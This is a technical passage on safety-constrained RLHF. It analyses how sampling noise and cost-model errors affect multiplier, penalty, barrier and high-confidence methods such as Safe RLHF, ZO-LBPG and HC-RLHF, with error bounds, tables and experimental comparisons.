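The multiplier λ adds up errors from past batches, so random errors partly cancel. Under the simple update rule, an error e in one batch changes λ by α·e, where α is the step size. The total effect of random errors grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the effect of a steady violation grows linearly. With α = 0.01 and a standard error of 1.5 per batch, 100 steps of noise typically shift λ by about 0.15, whereas a steady violation of 1.5 raises it by 1.5.

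Safe RLHF's update rule changes the multiplier λ faster when λ is large, which also amplifies noise in the cost estimates. At the step size of 0.04 used in later rounds, an error of 1.5 in the average cost changes λ by about 6% when λ is 1 and by about 35% when λ is 5.

Some remedies for oscillation also increase the effect of noise. The proportional term in a PID controller passes the latest error directly into λ. The optimistic rule's forecast is about 2.2 times as noisy as a single estimate, but the extra noise doesn't accumulate because each estimate is doubled in one update and subtracted in the next.

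With a rectified penalty, noise can switch the full weight w on or off from one batch to the next. Over many batches, the average weight on cost is therefore w times the share of batches that appear unsafe. Training settles roughly where this average equals the right multiplier. If the right multiplier is 1, the steps are small and the noise follows a bell curve, the results are:

| Weight w | Batches that must appear unsafe | Where the model settles |
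|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 91% | 1.3 standard errors over the limit |
| 2 | 50% | On the limit |
| 20 | 5% | 1.6 standard errors inside the limit |

Without noise, all three weights would lead to the same model. Noise smooths out the kink that makes the penalty exact, so a small weight allows violations and a large one keeps the model further inside the limit than necessary. Pandit and colleagues trained on four processors, and their settings list four prompts per processor. If each average covered 16 responses with scores between 0 and 1, its standard error could be as high as 0.125, which is large next to limits of 0.4 and 0.5.

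A barrier weights cost by μ/m, where m is the measured margin, so noise in the cost model enters the denominator. With μ = 0.01 and a true margin of 0.01, the weight should be 1. If the measured margin is 0.005 too low, the weight doubles to 2, and if it is 0.005 too high, the weight falls to 0.67. These two weights average 1.33, so noise makes the barrier more cautious on average as well as less steady. An error larger than the margin can make a safe model appear unsafe, in which case a strict barrier is undefined and a relaxed one applies its maximum weight.

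The same errors have very different effects on the three methods. Here the true margin is always 0.01, and the multiplier starts at 1 with a step size of 0.6:

| Measured margin | Multiplier after one step | Rectified penalty, w = 2 | Relaxed barrier, μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.991 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.010 (correct) | 0.994 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.005 | 0.997 | 0 | 2 |
| −0.005 | 1.003 | 2 | 100 |

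The barrier's quick response to a shrinking margin, its main advantage over a multiplier, is also what exposes it to noise.

### How accurate a barrier's measurements must be

Chen and colleagues worked out how these errors affect ZO-LBPG, their strict-barrier algorithm. The weight μ/m multiplies the harmlessness gradient in each update, so it also multiplies any error in that gradient. An error in the margin changes the weight itself, by about μ/m² times the error. For one constraint, their theorem bounds the error in the combined gradient by

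e_g · (1 + 4μ/(3m)) + e_m · 8Lμ/(3m²)

where e_g is the largest error in the helpfulness or harmlessness gradient, e_m is the largest error in the margin, and L is the fastest rate at which average harmlessness can change as the parameters move. The bound holds if e_m is at most an eighth of the margin.

The algorithm guarantees only that the margin m stays above a fixed fraction of μ. When m is about the size of μ, μ/m is about 1, but μ/m² is about 1/μ, or 20 at μ = 0.05. As μ shrinks, the error in the margin must therefore shrink in proportion to μ², while the error in the gradients needs to shrink only in proportion to μ.

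This is much of the reason the algorithm needs so many human judgements. To get within ε of the best reward, μ must shrink in proportion to ε, so the margin must be accurate to about ε². Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of responses, so each step needs about 1/ε⁴ responses. Each response needs about 1/ε² judges, and training takes about 1/ε² steps, so measuring the margin takes about 1/ε⁸ judgements in total. Halving ε multiplies that number by 256.

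The number of judges per response matters because the algorithm uses a nonlinear function to convert the share of favourable votes into a score, so random variation in the votes biases the average score. With 256 judges and a true approval rate of 75%, the score is about 0.005 too high on average. Using more judges per response reduces this error, but sampling more responses doesn't.

### Averages, confidence bounds and a final test

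The simplest remedy for sampling noise is a moving average, which both L3Ms and Safe RLHF use. If each new average keeps 90% of the old one and takes 10% from the latest batch, the standard error falls as much as it would with a batch 19 times larger, but the average reflects costs from about nine steps earlier. With a barrier, the model can therefore cross the limit while the average still shows a positive margin.

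ZO-LBPG subtracts an allowance for error from the measured margin, which makes the weight on cost more likely to be too high than too low. The allowance has to be small compared with the true margin. If the allowance is 0.005 and the true margin is 0.01, the measured margin can be as low as 0.005, and subtracting the allowance leaves zero. If the true margin is 0.04, the same allowance leaves between 0.03 and 0.04, so the weight is at most a third too high. In this second case the allowance is one-eighth of the true margin, which is the condition in Chen and colleagues' theorem.

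Their Qwen experiment didn't meet that condition. The margin settled near 0.17, which required an allowance of about 0.02, but the allowance was about 0.14. Reducing it to 0.02 would take about 45 times as many responses, or roughly 46,000 per step. The run stayed inside the limit, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't strictly apply to it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a final test to the Lagrangian method. Its algorithm, HC-RLHF, first sets aside some prompts. It trains on the rest with a multiplier, but replaces the average cost in the constraint with a deliberately pessimistic bound:

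average cost + K · standard deviation of cost ≤ d

The factor K depends on the batch size, the number of reserved prompts and the chance of failure that the developers will accept. After training, the model answers the reserved prompts, and the algorithm uses Student's t-test to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost of those answers. It returns the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

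The reserved prompts matter because training repeatedly adjusts the model to the same data, which makes scores on that data too favourable. The inflated bound improves the chance of passing the final test. Suppose costs have a standard deviation of 5, batches contain 128 responses, the test uses 4,000 prompts and the accepted chance of failure is 10%. With the paper's settings, training targets an average cost about 2.5 points below the limit, while the test requires only about 0.1. Most of the difference is margin that the test doesn't need, although training can also meet the bound by making costs less variable.

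The whole procedure is guaranteed to return an unsafe model at most 10% of the time, but a returned model can be less than 90% likely to be safe. For example, if training always produced models slightly over the limit, up to 10% would pass the test, and every model that passed would be unsafe.

The researchers ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with resampled sets of 1,000 training examples and a 10% failure limit. It never returned a model that exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. If the runs were independent, this would rule out failure rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which narrowly supports the claimed 10% limit. Every trained model passed the final test, so the experiment shows that pessimistic training worked but not that the test can catch an unsafe model.

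In a second experiment, they trained Llama 3.2-3B once at each of five limits. HC-RLHF met all of them, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but exceeded −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. For harmlessness, it preferred HC-RLHF's 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties, but this difference could be due to chance. For helpfulness, it preferred HC-RLHF's 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times, so the pessimistic bound didn't make that model less helpful than the Safe RLHF model.

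### How accurate cost models are

Dai and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's cost models on held-out data in each of their three rounds:

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a response as safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |
| Identify the more harmful of two responses | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |

Classification accuracy fell after the first round, when researchers began adding prompts from attacks on the latest model. Those prompts probably produced more borderline responses.

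The ranking scores look weak partly because the human labels are noisy. Annotators agreed on safety only 66.53% of the time. If this figure refers to choosing between two responses, and annotators make independent errors at the same rate, each one is right about 79% of the time. A perfect cost model would then match only 79% of individual labels, so 74% to 76% is close to the best possible score.

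A classifier with 85% accuracy can badly misestimate how often a model is harmful. Suppose it correctly labels 85% of safe responses and 85% of unsafe ones. For a model with a true harm rate of 2.45%, the rate for Beaver-v3, it would give an estimate of about 17%, and most of the flagged responses would be safe. Even a model that was always safe would have a measured rate of 15%, so no model could meet a limit of 10%. The scorer that overestimated refusals in Han's experiment had this kind of error.

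Harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues replaced their cost model with the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier. They argue that rankings indicate which direction is safer, while the safe and unsafe labels show when the model has met the limit.

### Whether ranking pushes safe responses over the limit

Pandit and colleagues argue the opposite, that the rankings cause systematic error. K responses to a prompt yield K(K − 1)/2 comparisons but only K safety labels. The paper argues that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, so that a safe response gets a positive score, which marks it as unsafe, because it keeps losing comparisons to an even safer one.

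Their counterexample fixes the score of a very safe response at −0.9. Let u be the score of a second safe response, which annotators always rank as more harmful than the first. With N comparisons and K labels, the value of u that minimises the loss satisfies

σ(u) = (N/K) · (1 − σ(u + 0.9))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Five responses give ten comparisons, so N/K is 2 and u comes out at about 0.1, just on the unsafe side.

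This counterexample doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published. Their loss includes the labels of both responses in each comparison, so the number of label terms grows with the number of comparisons. With equal weight on the two terms, N/K becomes 1 and u becomes −0.45, which is on the safe side. In general, if a safe response scores above zero, its label pushes the score down harder than a comparison with a lower-scoring safe response pushes it up. Ranking can still raise the scores of safe responses towards zero, and a network trained on limited data can still make mistakes, but the counterexample doesn't show a structural flaw in Safe RLHF.

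The concern applies more strongly to HC-RLHF, whose cost model learns only from comparisons. Adding a constant to all its scores would leave every comparison unchanged, so training does not make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. A high-confidence guarantee that the average cost is below zero therefore does not correspond to any fixed level of harm.

#### Tests of the two cost models

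Pandit and colleagues also compared the cost models directly. Theirs is a Llama 2 chat model that they fine-tuned on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, including harmless responses with alarming words. They generated responses to 1,000 prompts with Safe RLHF's model and with their own, scored them with both cost models and had experts check the results:

| Responses from | Cost model | Passed as safe | Experts agreed |
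|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 94 | 86 |
| Safe RLHF | New | 786 | 714 |
| New model | Safe RLHF's | 230 | 217 |
| New model | New | 898 | 842 |

When either cost model classified a response as safe, experts agreed more than 90% of the time. The two models differed in how many safe responses they rejected. Experts confirmed at least 714 of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, but its cost model classified only 86 of those as safe. Rejecting safe responses makes the enforced limit too strict, which leaves unused margin but doesn't allow more harm.

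The results on XSTest were similar. Pandit and colleagues weighted the benchmark's harmless prompts at 70% of the score and its harmful ones at 30%. Their cost model scored 0.91 on Safe RLHF's responses and 0.96 on the new model's, while Safe RLHF's cost model scored 0.07 and 0.32. Human judges scored 0.89 and 0.92. Because the judges' verdict is the standard, the new cost model's slightly higher scores don't mean it did better than they did.

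These tests favour the new cost model partly because the team that built it also collected the 1,000 prompts, designed the training data to cover the old model's suspected weakness and chose the XSTest weighting. Pandit and colleagues also tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data. It caught all 534 unsafe responses but passed only 44 of 466 safe ones, an accuracy of 58%, far below the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues reported. A different version of the model, a different prompt format or a shifted threshold could explain the gap. A shifted threshold fits the pattern especially well, because it would make the model label nearly every response unsafe. The new cost model, retrained on Safe RLHF's training data, classified 97% of the same examples correctly.

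The choice of cost model affected training. In the JailbreakBench experiment that swapped each component separately, the new cost model raised the share of safe responses by 14 percentage points with the multiplier and by 24 points with the rectified penalty. Replacing the multiplier with the penalty produced slightly smaller gains.

### Guarantees about scores and guarantees about harm

The guarantees for these methods cover different errors, but none guarantees a limit on actual harm. Pandit and colleagues' penalty theorem assumes that developers know the expected score exactly, so it covers neither sampling noise nor systematic error. HC-RLHF covers sampling noise in the learned score, provided users' prompts resemble the held-out prompts. Its developers acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, which could weaken the guarantee.

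ZO-LBPG tracks true harm more closely because people judge the responses, but a danger that every judge misses would not reduce the measured margin. Chen and colleagues' language-model experiment couldn't reveal this problem because its simulated judges used the same cost scores as the final evaluation.

Developers could extend HC-RLHF's final test to true harm by having people label the responses to the reserved prompts. If the labels were correct and a random sample of 59 responses contained no harmful ones, the developers could be 95% confident that the harm rate was below 5%. A model with Beaver-v3's harm rate of 2.45% would pass this test less than a quarter of the time, so developers would do better to label several hundred responses and allow a few harmful ones.
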